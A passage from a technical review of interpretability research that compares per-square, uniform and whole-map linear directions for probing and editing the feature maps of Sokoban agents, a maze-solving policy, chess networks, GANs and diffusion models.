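Random vectors often divert the agent too, presumably because almost any disturbance can spoil the short route. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's route. The trained vectors have a moderate advantage over random ones for the box's route in layer 1 and a large advantage elsewhere.

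Each set contained 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, so the same 32 weights had to work at many different squares. A separate vector for each square evidently isn't necessary. However, the success rates are averages over all the levels, so the edit could still work less well at some squares.

In another set of levels, the agent normally blocks a corridor with its first push and fails. Adding the vectors for a better plan let it solve many of these levels, so the edits can improve its play as well as disrupt it. In layer 2, however, the box edits worked no better than adding random vectors, even though the 1 × 1 probe predicts box pushes most accurately there, so the layer where a probe is most accurate isn't necessarily the best one to edit.

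### Numbers that belong to the whole board

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their board has 10 × 10 squares, with walls around the edge. At each square they used 64 numbers per layer, 32 from the memory and 32 from the layer's output.

The paper compared three linear probes for the agent's value estimate, which is its prediction of how much reward it will still collect. A whole-map probe uses all 6,400 numbers in a layer, a mean-pooled probe uses the 64 channel averages over the board, and a per-square probe uses the 64 numbers at one square.

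| Probe for the value estimate | Weights per layer | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 6,400 | 97.7–99.7% |
| Mean-pooled | 64 | 95.2–99.5% |
| Per square | 64 | 41.0–79.2% |

The ranges cover the different layers. A uniform direction can therefore read nearly everything that a whole-map direction can, with a hundredth as many weights. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that both probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. Each step slightly reduces the reward, so the number of steps left largely determines the value. A uniform direction gives this count if each square has a signal for "the agent will step here".

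The best unit therefore depends on the concept, even within one layer. A future push belongs to one square and can be read well with a channel direction there, whereas reading the value, which belongs to the whole board, takes a uniform direction. A single square still explains 41% or more of the value, probably because each layer feeds the pooled values back to every position.

The agent sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, apparently to gain time for planning. A whole-map probe detected this behavior poorly, with an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes.

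Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the plan, using a more careful method than adding a whole probe vector. For a probe direction p and a channel vector h, they made the smallest change that raises the score p · h to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − p · h) p / ‖p‖²

For example, the direction (1, 2) gives the channel vector (0, 1) a score of 2. To raise the score to 12, the edit adds 10 × (1, 2)/5 = (2, 4), which gives (2, 5). If the score is already 12 or more, nothing changes.

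On difficult standard levels, editing the box direction at a square changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when a success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Some failures may have occurred because the agent tended to resist pushes that would get a box stuck. Editing the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases by the same two measures.

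Bush and colleagues found the reverse, that edits to the agent's route worked better than edits to the box's. The levels may explain the difference. Bush and colleagues' agent-route levels require a long walk without a box, whereas on ordinary levels the agent spends much of its time pushing boxes, and while it pushes one, its direction follows from the box's. The two groups also edited different numbers of squares. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the box or agent currently was, and note that the rest of the map still contained the old plan.

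### Single channels that store the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same network and found they could read most of the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 output channels of the three layers by hand. Twenty channels are active at a square if a box will move in a particular direction from there, ten do the same for the agent, and another 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 "path channels". Of the rest, eight mark objects such as targets, eight represent the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

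Each kind of move has several path channels, such as the six that represent pushing a box to the right. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two plans for a square that different boxes will cross at different times. "Push right" therefore corresponds to more than one direction in the network, even at a single square.

The kernels between these channels build up the stored plan square by square. Let r_p be the activation for "push right" at square p. A box pushed right from p − 1 arrives at p, so one part of a kernel adds a multiple of r_(p−1) to r_p, which extends the plan forwards. Another part adds a multiple of r_(p+1), which extends the plan backwards from a target. Weaker connections between channels for different directions produce turns. Walls contribute negative values, and the same kernels spread these back along the path, which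 erases it. Where two plans conflict at a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

A single layer relates each square to its neighbours, and repeated layers build up a route across the board. A narrow readout can therefore work for a concept that depends on distant walls and targets.

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

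They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the probe edits from the earlier paper:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for boxes | 82.5% |
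| Probe direction for the agent | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a representation that predicts the plan but doesn't cause it, because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap in success rates is large enough to support this for the agent's direction, but for boxes it is 3.8 percentage points, with uncertainties of more than 2 points on each side, and the two papers used different sets of positions. A probe direction that succeeds in 82.5% of cases clearly has a causal effect, though the effect may be untidy.

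The labels are also only approximate. Predictions of each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the future moves had an average correlation of 66% with the actual activations for box channels and 51% for agent channels. For box channels, the correlation was 21% using the board alone, so future moves account for most of what the predictions capture, but much remains unexplained. An automatic version of the labelling found similar channels in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

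### Channels that are out of line with the board

Many channels are shifted relative to the board, so a square's information is not always stored at that square. In the appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues measured these shifts by comparing each channel with the board's contents and the future moves at every displacement of up to two squares, and keeping the best match. Of the 96 channels, 71 are shifted. All but one of these are shifted by a single square, counting diagonals, and all but one are shifted up, left or both.

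The likely cause is the two 4 × 4 kernels that first process the board. A kernel of even width has no central square, so its output is shifted slightly to one side. Later layers can compensate because their kernels also cover neighboring squares. The wall around the board also helps, since a one-square shift never pushes anything off the edge.

The channel vector at one position can therefore contain information about several squares. If channel c is displaced by δ_c, the readout for square p should be

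Σ_c w_c x_(p+δ_c, c)

where x_(q, c) is the value of channel c at position q. This has one weight per channel, like a channel direction, but it takes the values from different positions, so it is a neighbourhood readout.

On the earlier ring, the channel vectors were (3, 0), (0, 1), (2, 5) and (0, 0), and the direction (1, 2) gave scores of 3, 2, 12 and 0. Shifting the first channel one step to the right changes the vectors to (0, 0), (3, 1), (0, 5) and (2, 0), and the same direction then gives scores of 0, 5, 10 and 2. The original scores return if each position's score uses the first-channel value from one step to its right. If the next layer's kernels make the same correction, the network computes what it did before.

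Whether a concept lies at a single position can depend on an arbitrary alignment of the channels. Yao and colleagues propose that a claim about linear representation should remain true under any rewriting of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. The claim that a channel direction reads a concept fails this test when the rewriting displaces one channel. The claim that the same small kernel reads the concept at every position still holds, provided the kernel is wide enough to cover the displacement. A uniform direction is unaffected, because displacing a channel doesn't change that channel's sum over the ring.

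Displaced channels could help explain some of the other results. They give a 3 × 3 probe an advantage over a 1 × 1 probe, even if each channel stores its information at a single position. They could also weaken edits, because a vector added at one square would encode information partly about that square and partly about its neighbours. Neither effect is necessarily present in Bush and colleagues' agent, which uses only 3 × 3 kernels and so is less likely to develop displaced channels.

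### From the agent's square to every square

The agent's next move is the direction that its plan gives for the square it is on. This isn't a linear concept, even for a whole-map direction. Suppose there are two squares, with one channel for the agent's position and one each for "left" and "right" in the plan. In one map, the agent is on square 1, and the plan is left at square 1 and right at square 2. In another, the agent is on square 2, and the plan is right at square 1 and left at square 2. The next move is left in both. Swapping the agent's position between the two maps makes the next move right in both but leaves the sum of the maps unchanged. The sum of their projections onto any whole-map direction is therefore unchanged too, so no such direction can put both "left" maps above a threshold and both "right" maps below it.

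A local, non-linear step solves the problem by isolating the square where the agent is present and the plan is "left". If the agent's channel and the "left" channel are each 1 when active and 0 otherwise, their sum reaches 2 only at that square. Subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with zero leaves a signal only there.

The network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined does something similar. Four of its channels, one for each direction, combine the plan with the agent's position and become active at the agent's square. The network takes each channel's maximum over the board and feeds it back to all positions. This produces four further channels, the pooled next-action channels, each of which is active across the whole board when the agent is about to move in its direction.

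The last map goes to a dense head, which has separate weights for every channel at every position, about 0.8 million in its first layer. Within one network, information about the next action therefore starts as a channel direction at one square, is copied to every square, and ends in a layer of whole-map directions. Editing either the local or the pooled channels controlled the action almost perfectly.

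Copying the action to every square probably makes the head's task easier. Otherwise the head would have to learn what "left" means separately for each square where the agent might stand, including squares it rarely visits.

The copies also make most of the head unnecessary. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained channel directions to read the next action at each square, then combined the scores mainly by averaging them across squares, with small contributions from the maximum and the share of squares with positive scores. This replacement for the head has 135 parameters and chose the same action as the original in 77.9% of cases on medium-difficulty levels.

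Unlike the head, the replacement works on a board of any size. With it, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions. A whole-map direction can't be applied to such a board, because it has no weights for the extra squares. On long zigzag levels, the network solved boards of up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, because the plan's activations faded with distance. Taufeeque and colleagues later raised the limit to 25 × 25 by multiplying the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2.

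Bush and colleagues also tried to read future actions with whole-map probes. For each of the next ten moves, they trained a probe with 10,240 weights on one layer's entire memory. These probes were only somewhat better than probes on the raw board. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent stores its plan as a map of moves rather than an ordered list of actions, so finding the third action would require following the path from the agent's square. The whole-map probes had 64 times as many weights as the 1 × 1 probes but did worse because the layer doesn't provide the agent's future actions in linear form.

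### Flattened boards in chess

Earlier work on chess used whole-map directions. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero, a system that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Following the CAV approach, they flattened the activations of each block of layers and used sparse linear probes to predict a single number for the whole position. Many of their concepts came from the scoring rules of ordinary chess programs, including the existence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), mobility, and a full evaluation of the position.

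Many of these concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from its input, so the network computes something relevant to them. McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes measure only correlation. They also applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which for convolutional layers usually treats each square as a sample instead of flattening the board.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't already know. They too flattened the board, so each concept is a vector with one weight for each activation in the layer. For each concept, they looked for the vector that satisfies a set of conditions and has the smallest sum of absolute weights. The conditions could concern a single position or a sequence of positions in which AlphaZero follows a plan.

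"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" kept the concepts that another network could learn from and that contained information missing from human games. It then used the concept vectors to choose example positions for four top grandmasters, who became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying them. This is strong evidence that the vectors were useful, but it doesn't show whether a concept should be a direction over channels or over the whole map, because shorter vectors with one entry per channel might have picked out equally good examples.

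Flattening is easier to justify here than for photographs. A chess position isn't equivalent to its shifted copies, since pawns promote on the last row and kings usually stay near their starting squares. Many of the concepts also describe the board as a whole. But some might need far fewer weights than a whole-map probe has. Mobility, for example, is the number of available moves, so a uniform direction could read it if each square had a signal for the moves that start there. A channel direction followed by a maximum over the squares could detect a passed pawn anywhere on the board. Comparing whole-map probes with these readouts would show which concepts depend on the arrangement of the squares.

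Both studies favour sparse vectors, which makes it risky to interpret where the weights fall. An L2 penalty favours a uniform direction over a located one, but a penalty on absolute weights doesn't. On the ring, the absolute weights add up to 12 for both the located direction with weights (4, 8) and its uniform average, which has weights (1, 2) at all four positions. A sparse vector may therefore concentrate on a few squares because of accidents in the training positions, even if the network represents the concept the same way everywhere.

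### Beyond one object per square

The evidence for storage at single squares doesn't depend entirely on the DRC's design. Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on a Sokoban agent with 24 ordinary residual blocks, no memory and no pooling. Again, 1 × 1 probes did well, and 3 × 3 probes did only slightly better. Edits with the probes' vectors worked best in the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. The vectors also had to be four times as long.

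Sokoban is close to an ideal case for channel directions because the rules are the same at every square, the state of a square depends only on its neighbours, and the concepts in the probing experiments were labels for individual squares. In a photograph, a dog can cover several positions of the feature map, and its edges needn't line up with them. Networks that steer through a maze from an image also tend to shrink the image, so positions in their feature maps needn't match the squares of the maze. If a 1 × 1 readout works in Sokoban, it is worth trying in networks that process photographs or maze images, with wider readouts as a check.

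Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13 × 13 maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the concept they had identified in Sokoban, the direction of the agent's next step onto each square. When they limited the labels to the next 16 moves, 1 × 1 probes could predict which squares the agent would visit, and 3 × 3 probes were hardly better. The 3 × 3 probes were much better than the 1 × 1 probes at predicting both the squares and the direction of travel.

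Bush and colleagues offer two explanations for the wider probe's success. The network may store only "the agent will come here soon" at each square, and the wider probe then computes the direction from neighbouring squares. Or the network may represent the direction itself across several adjacent positions. Wider probes would succeed in both cases, so probing can't distinguish them, but an edit might. The second explanation would be more likely if adding a 3 × 3 pattern reversed the agent's direction along a corridor, while changes to the "will come here soon" signal could only add squares to its route or remove them.

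## Editing the feature maps of maze-solving agents and image generators

In a network that plays Sokoban, adding a vector at one position of the feature map can change the plan for one square of the board. Edits are harder to target in networks that take an image of their surroundings as input and downsample it.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited a network that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The network has 15 convolutional layers, and Langosco and colleagues had trained it in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

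The network receives a 64 × 64 image of a 25 × 25 grid. The layer that Mini and colleagues edited, about halfway through, has 16 × 16 positions and 128 channels, for a total of 32,768 values. Each maze square covers 0.64 of a position in each direction. After its last convolution the network flattens the map, so the output head can treat positions differently.

### The cheese vector

To make a "cheese vector", Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times. The vector is the difference between the two feature maps:

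D = x(with cheese) − x(without cheese)

The edit replaced the feature map x with x + αD at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. Setting α = −1 subtracts D. This edit is trivial at the starting square, where it gives exactly the map without cheese, but not at other squares, because the mouse's new position has changed the map.

They measured the effect at the "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to step towards the cheese, but adding it made no difference. In an earlier blog post with the same title, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) also tried adding random numbers of similar size. This made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector has a different effect from disturbing the network at random.

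The cheese vector is a whole-map direction, but the two mazes used to compute it differ in only a few pixels, and each convolution passes information only a short distance. Turner and colleagues point out that at this layer, cheese in the top-left corner can affect only part of the 16 × 16 grid, so the vector is zero everywhere else. It should therefore behave like a located direction, or like a patch a few positions wide.

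Subtracting a located direction should remove the cheese only if the cheese is in its original place. Suppose that the ring of four positions is empty except for cheese, which adds (1, 2) at its position, and that the next layer applies the weights (1, 2) and replaces negative results with zero. Cheese at position 2 scores 5, and subtracting (1, 2) there reduces the score to 0. If the cheese is at position 0 instead, the same edit changes the score at position 2 from 0 to −5, which the next layer replaces with 0, and the cheese still scores 5. Subtracting a uniform direction, with (1, 2) at every position, would remove the cheese wherever it was.

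The real vector behaved like the one tied to a location. Turner and colleagues took the vector from one maze and subtracted it in another, which had no effect. Subtracting it in a third maze, with different walls but the cheese in the original place, made the mouse ignore the cheese. From examples like these, Mini and colleagues judged that a vector transfers if the cheese in the new maze is within about two squares of its position in the original. Two squares correspond to 1.28 positions in the feature map, which is a plausible tolerance if the vector covers a few neighbouring positions.

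A whole-map vector computed with the cheese in one place fails when the cheese is elsewhere, even if cheese has the same channel direction everywhere. The failure therefore doesn't show that the network represents cheese differently in different places. Testing that would require moving the vector along with the cheese, but Mini and colleagues computed a new vector for each maze.

Grietzer suggested that adding the vector does nothing because it only signals cheese that the network has already detected, whereas subtracting it may hide the cheese at that place. In the ring example, adding the vector raises the score from 5 to 10, which makes no difference if the later layers depend only on whether the score is above some threshold. Adding the vector to mazes without cheese would be a more informative test. Subtracting the vector isn't fully equivalent to hiding the cheese, since in at least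 one maze the mouse behaved differently after the subtraction than it did with no cheese present.

### One activation at a chosen place

Grietzer then looked through the channels that the cheese vector changes. Channel 55 was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive values moved with it, as translation equivariance predicts. Mini and colleagues found by visual inspection that 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese in this way.

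Mini and colleagues then set channel 55 to 5.5 at one position and left the other 32,767 values unchanged, which is about the smallest edit that can target a location. The mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers chose the value 5.5 on a single maze and then used it at positions all over many mazes, so this edit, unlike the cheese vector, tests whether the same channel value has the same effect in different places.

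To measure success, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t moves on the shortest path there:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t)

For a path of two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, P is 0.6. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647, and setting all eleven channels to 1 at the chosen position gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either. These figures aren't success rates, because if P is 0.9 for a path of 20 moves, the mouse has only a 12% chance of following it without a detour.

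The edit's success depended strongly on the target's position. P averaged about 0.9 on the route from the start to the top-right corner, but was below 0.3 at 25 steps from that route. The later layers probably just give less weight to cheese in some places, which would produce this pattern even if the channel direction for cheese were the same everywhere. The unedited mouse also tends to stay near this route, and it is less likely to go for real cheese the farther the cheese is from the top-right corner. At every distance, the mouse was more likely to go to the target with the edit than without it.

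The eleven channels differ in their effects. Turner and colleagues found that editing channel 88 did much the same thing as editing channel 55, but that channel 42 seemed to matter only in certain parts of the maze.

Mini and colleagues attribute the advantage of real cheese to other cheese-seeking mechanisms they hadn't found. The size of the edit could also explain it, since real cheese can change all 128 channels at several neighbouring positions, while the edit changes eleven channels at one. The missing effect could come from the other channels, the neighbouring positions or both. Only a contribution from the neighbouring positions would count against treating a single channel vector as the unit.

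In another experiment, they replaced the eleven channels across the whole map with values from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, along with some other information.

### A vector for the top-right corner

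In a follow-up post, *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner described a "top-right vector". He made it by opening a path to the top-right corner of a maze and subtracting the original maze's feature map from the new one. Adding the vector while the mouse moved drew the mouse to the corner. At half strength the effect was small, and at twenty times full strength the mouse favoured moving down or left. Subtracting the vector had no effect, which Turner could not explain.

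The vector seems to be tied to a place in the picture, although its name suggests an abstract goal. A vector taken from one large maze worked in another, and in a third it pushed the mouse up and then right but not quite to the corner. A vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the centre of a larger one. Small mazes have padding around them, so their top-right corner can lie near the middle of the picture. We would expect these results if the vector marks a path or destination at fixed coordinates.

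Turner also found that when he added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. He was surprised that the two effects combined so well, but this is less surprising if the vectors mostly affect different parts of the map, because combining them then amounts to making two separate local edits. Two concepts combining properly at the same position would be better evidence for Olah's "composition as addition."

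Turner repeated the cheese experiment on other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese placed in smaller or larger regions of the maze. Subtracting the vector worked for essentially every network that went out of its way to get cheese.

### Several goals in the same channels

Single channels are less informative in the maze game that the University of Cape Town project studied, which has coloured keys and a gem. The agent normally collects the blue key, the green key, the red key and the gem, in that order. The project compared runs through the same maze with a different object at the end of the path. The same channels were active each time, so none was reserved for a particular object. Their average values rose and fell almost in parallel, but at different levels for different objects.

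One edit added the same number to every channel at every position in a layer. In this report's terms, this is a uniform direction with equal channel weights. In a maze with four arms and no locks, the unedited agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time. In the second layer, adding 0.3 sent it to the red key 75% of the time.

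"Green key" would be the wrong name for this uniform direction, because adding a constant makes the map look like one from later in the game, when the blue key has gone. Early in a game, the fourth layer has strongly negative values in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and these values rise towards zero as the agent collects the objects. One channel's average went from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. The resemblance to a later map explains the switch to green, but not why subtracting a constant leads to red.

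A second edit, applied only at certain positions, affected where the agent would go, whereas the uniform edit had affected which object it pursued. Setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms made the agent go to the remaining arm every time. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm, whichever object was there.

If objects differ only in how strongly they activate a shared channel, Olah's "intensity as scaling" doesn't hold for that channel, because a higher value means a different object, not more of the same one. The objects may still be linearly readable from several channels together. Suppose blue, green and red give 1, 2 and 3 in one channel. No threshold on that channel separates green from the other two. If a second channel has the values 1, 4 and 9, the weights (4, −1) give scores of 3, 4 and 3, so a threshold can separate green. Linear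 probes identified the current target with more than 96% accuracy in the second, third and fourth layers.

### Uniform and whole-map edits in a chess network

The most direct comparison of the two units comes from chess. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) edited Maia, a convolutional network that predicts the moves of human players at a given level. They wanted it to find the right move more often in puzzles with forks, pins or skewers, three common tactics.

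For each tactic, they took 40 puzzles, calculated how a small change to the activations would affect the probability of the right move in each, and averaged these gradients into a vector. One version of the vector has a single weight per channel, which is added at all 64 squares. The other has a separate weight for each channel at each square. The edits cover six layers of 64 channels each, so the first version has 384 weights per tactic and the second has 24,576.

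They scaled each vector to change the network's move probabilities by about the same amount, then tested it on new puzzles. The logarithm of the right move's probability rose by an average of 0.403 with the uniform version and 0.208 with the whole-map version, so a typical probability rose by about 50% and 23% respectively. When they added the vectors for all three tactics at once, the average increases were 0.805 and 0.443, although the uniform vectors also changed the network's overall behaviour more in this case.

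At each square p, the whole-map vector contains g_p, the gradient for that square's activations, while the uniform vector contains the sum of these gradients over all squares. Apart from its length, the uniform vector is the whole-map vector averaged over all squares, so averaging nearly doubled the gain.

This is good evidence that a uniform edit is the better choice with 40 puzzles, but weaker evidence about how Maia represents a fork. Since a fork can occur almost anywhere on the board, 40 puzzles provide few examples for any one square, and the whole-map vector may reflect where the forks in those puzzles were. The uniform version improved little beyond 40 puzzles, reaching 0.404 with 80. Poupart and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the whole-map version, which could improve more with extra data. They also caution that a vector's effect on behaviour doesn't by itself establish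 what the vector means.

The choice of layer mattered about as much as the choice of unit. A uniform edit in only the first of the six layers had a gain of 0.417, compared with 0.152 in only the last. An edit in the first layer passes through many more convolutions, which can combine it with the pieces on the board.

### Doors that appear only on buildings

An image generator's output is a picture, so one can see where an edit has taken effect, which is harder with a game-playing agent. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image and is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) edited generators of churches, bedrooms and other scenes.

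They looked for 20 of a layer's 512 channels that control a given kind of object, such as doors. They gave each channel a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to maximise the difference in door pixels between images with the channels on and images with them off. A penalty kept the weights small, and they used the 20 channels with the largest weights. They switched the channels off at a position by setting them to zero, and on by setting each channel c to a constant k_c, its average value where doors occur. They used the same 20 constants for every image and position.

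Setting the door channels at a single position often added a door to a church, but the result depended on what the image already showed there. On buildings, the new doors suited the wall in size, orientation and material. The edit worked especially well on windows or bricks, and it could enlarge an existing door. In the sky or on trees, it produced no door.

Sky positions could still use the same vector for doors. Bau and colleagues traced the same edit through the later layers and found that it caused larger changes near buildings than near sky and trees. The later layers evidently combine the door signal with its surroundings. This is compatible with equivariance, which guarantees the same effect only if the surroundings move along with the edit. A shared channel direction remains a good description if a door vector works on similar walls at the left and right but not in the sky between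 them.

Removing objects also had limits. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 channels removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. Alternatively, information about chairs may be spread over more than 20 channels.

### Smiles in the bottleneck of a diffusion model

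A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many steps. At each step, a network called a U-Net shrinks the noisy image to a small feature map, the bottleneck, then enlarges it. Kwon and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding a vector to the bottleneck can change the content of the image. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) summarises three properties of these edits: the same vector has the same effect on different images, a longer vector has a stronger effect, and the effects of several vectors add up.

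These resemble Olah's two properties but concern whole-map directions. Haas and colleagues subtracted the bottleneck maps of an unsmiling person from those of a smiling person. Adding a fifth of the difference to a new face's maps made that face smile. They also flattened the maps from many generated faces and applied principal component analysis. Adding some of the main components changed a face's pose, smile, or apparent age or gender. Random vectors of the same length caused only minor changes, and longer ones degraded the image.

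The success of a whole-map smile vector could be misleading about whether the concept is a whole-map direction or a channel direction. The model was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the eyes and mouth are usually in about the same places. A smile vector from one face can therefore work on another, just as a cheese vector works in another maze with the cheese in the same place. If a face were off-centre, the vector would probably need to be shifted too.

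The alignment of the faces would also explain why principal component analysis found recognisable attributes. If the data included every shifted copy of each image, the components of the flattened maps would be waves. Aligned photographs of faces are far from meeting that condition, so a component can weight the mouth and the eyes separately.

Haas and colleagues found more local edits by calculating which changes to the bottleneck most affect a chosen region of one image. These vectors opened or closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and had similar effects on other faces. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) refines this method by separating directions specific to one region from those it shares with the rest of the image. Both methods select a vector by where it changes the picture, so a vector with a local effect can still have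 weights across the whole bottleneck.

A U-Net also has connections that skip the bottleneck, so when Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck maps of two images, attributes such as gender changed places but the backgrounds stayed. In Kwon and colleagues' procedure, as *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes it, the edited map affects only the estimate of the finished image, during the earlier, noisier steps. The other term in each step, which keeps part of the noise, uses the unedited map. Haas and colleagues used the edited map for both terms and found that the edit still worked, though less strongly.

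### What a successful edit can prove

The edits differ in how many numbers they use and in whether anyone has tried the same numbers at different positions:

| Edit | Form | Numbers chosen | Same numbers at different positions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right vectors | Whole-map, mostly local | 32,768 each | No |
| Channel 55 in the maze | One channel, one position | 1 | Yes, one position at a time |
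| Constant in the keys-and-gem game | Uniform | 1 | Yes, all at once |
| Chess tactic, uniform version | Uniform | 384 | Yes, all at once |
| Chess tactic, whole-map version | Whole-map | 24,576 | No |
| Doors in a GAN | 20 channels, one position | 20 | Yes, one position at a time |
| Smiles in a diffusion model | Whole-map | Every value in the bottleneck | No |

A successful whole-map edit is weak evidence about which kind of direction the network uses. Located and uniform directions are special cases of whole-map directions, so the difference between two real feature maps will contain the concept in any of these forms. A short vector that works at many positions is more informative, because it shows that the later layers don't need separate weights for each position. It still doesn't show that the network normally keeps the concept at one position, since part of a pattern may be enough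 to trigger the later layers.

Comparisons between units also depend on the size of the edit. On a 16 × 16 map, a uniform vector with the same total length as a located one has only a sixteenth of its length at each position. If the two have the same length at each position, the uniform vector is sixteen times longer overall. Neither comparison is obviously fair. Poupart and colleagues instead match the effect on the output. They multiply a vector v by

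α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

where ε is the permitted change in the move probabilities and F measures how sensitive those probabilities are to the activations. If ε is 0.1 and vᵀFv is 5, α is 0.2. This seems the best of the three options, although the formula is accurate only for small edits.

An edit can also succeed by producing activations that never occur naturally. In the keys-and-gem game, most of the values that redirected the agent when set at a single position were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Such edits show how the later layers respond to an extreme input, which may differ from how they respond in an ordinary game. Taking values from real inputs helps, as with the constants for doors, but even these can be unnatural when combined with the sky. A uniform edit raises a similar problem because it signals the concept at every position.

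Conversely, an edit may fail in one corner just because a flattened output head does not use that corner. To check, one can measure the change in a layer before the head or put the real object in the same corner.

### Applying the same vector at new positions

A fairer test would find a vector at some positions and use it at others. For the maze agent, one could place cheese at a set of training squares and record the change in the feature map each time. Let D(p) be the change when the cheese is at map position p. Centring these changes on the cheese and averaging them gives a shared pattern

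d_r = average over p of D(p)_(p+r)

where r is the offset from the cheese. The next step is to take mazes without cheese, choose a position q that had no part in finding the pattern, and add d_r at q + r. Using only r = 0 tests a single channel vector, and using the nine offsets of a 3 × 3 patch tests a wider pattern.

The edit's effect at q should be compared with that of real cheese there:

R(q) = effect of the edit at q / effect of real cheese at q

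Dividing by the effect of real cheese corrects for most of the differences in how the head responds at each position. With the flattened head from the earlier ring example, a box changes the output by 5, 5, 0 and −5 at the four positions. A vector that reproduces the box perfectly causes the same changes, so R is 1 everywhere except at the third position, where a box has no effect and R is undefined. Without the correction, the vector would seem to work at only two of the four positions.

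The test also needs a vector found at q from other mazes with cheese there. If a single shared channel vector does as well as this local one, cheese has the same channel direction at both sets of positions. If the shared 3 × 3 pattern does clearly better than the single vector, cheese is represented by a pattern across neighbouring positions. If the local vector works and every shared pattern fails, the network treats positions differently, and a whole-map description is justified. Random patterns of the same size and shape would show how much of the effect comes merely from disturbing the feature map.

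Downsampling could make even a perfectly shared representation fail the test in this maze. Moving the cheese by n squares moves it by 0.64n positions in the feature map. This is a whole number only when n is a multiple of 25, and the grid is only 25 squares wide, so no move within the maze gives an exact shift. A move of 11 squares comes close, at 7.04 positions, so it would be sensible to start with moves like that and then average patterns from many different offsets.

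The closest existing experiments are editing channel 55 across the maze and inserting doors at random positions. But Bau and colleagues chose their channels using positions from all over the image, and neither experiment compared the shared values with values found separately at each position. A generator also has no input image in which to place a real door. A fair version of the door experiment would find the door vector on walls in one half of the image and test it on similar walls in the other half, so that a failure couldn't be due to trying to put a door in the sky.
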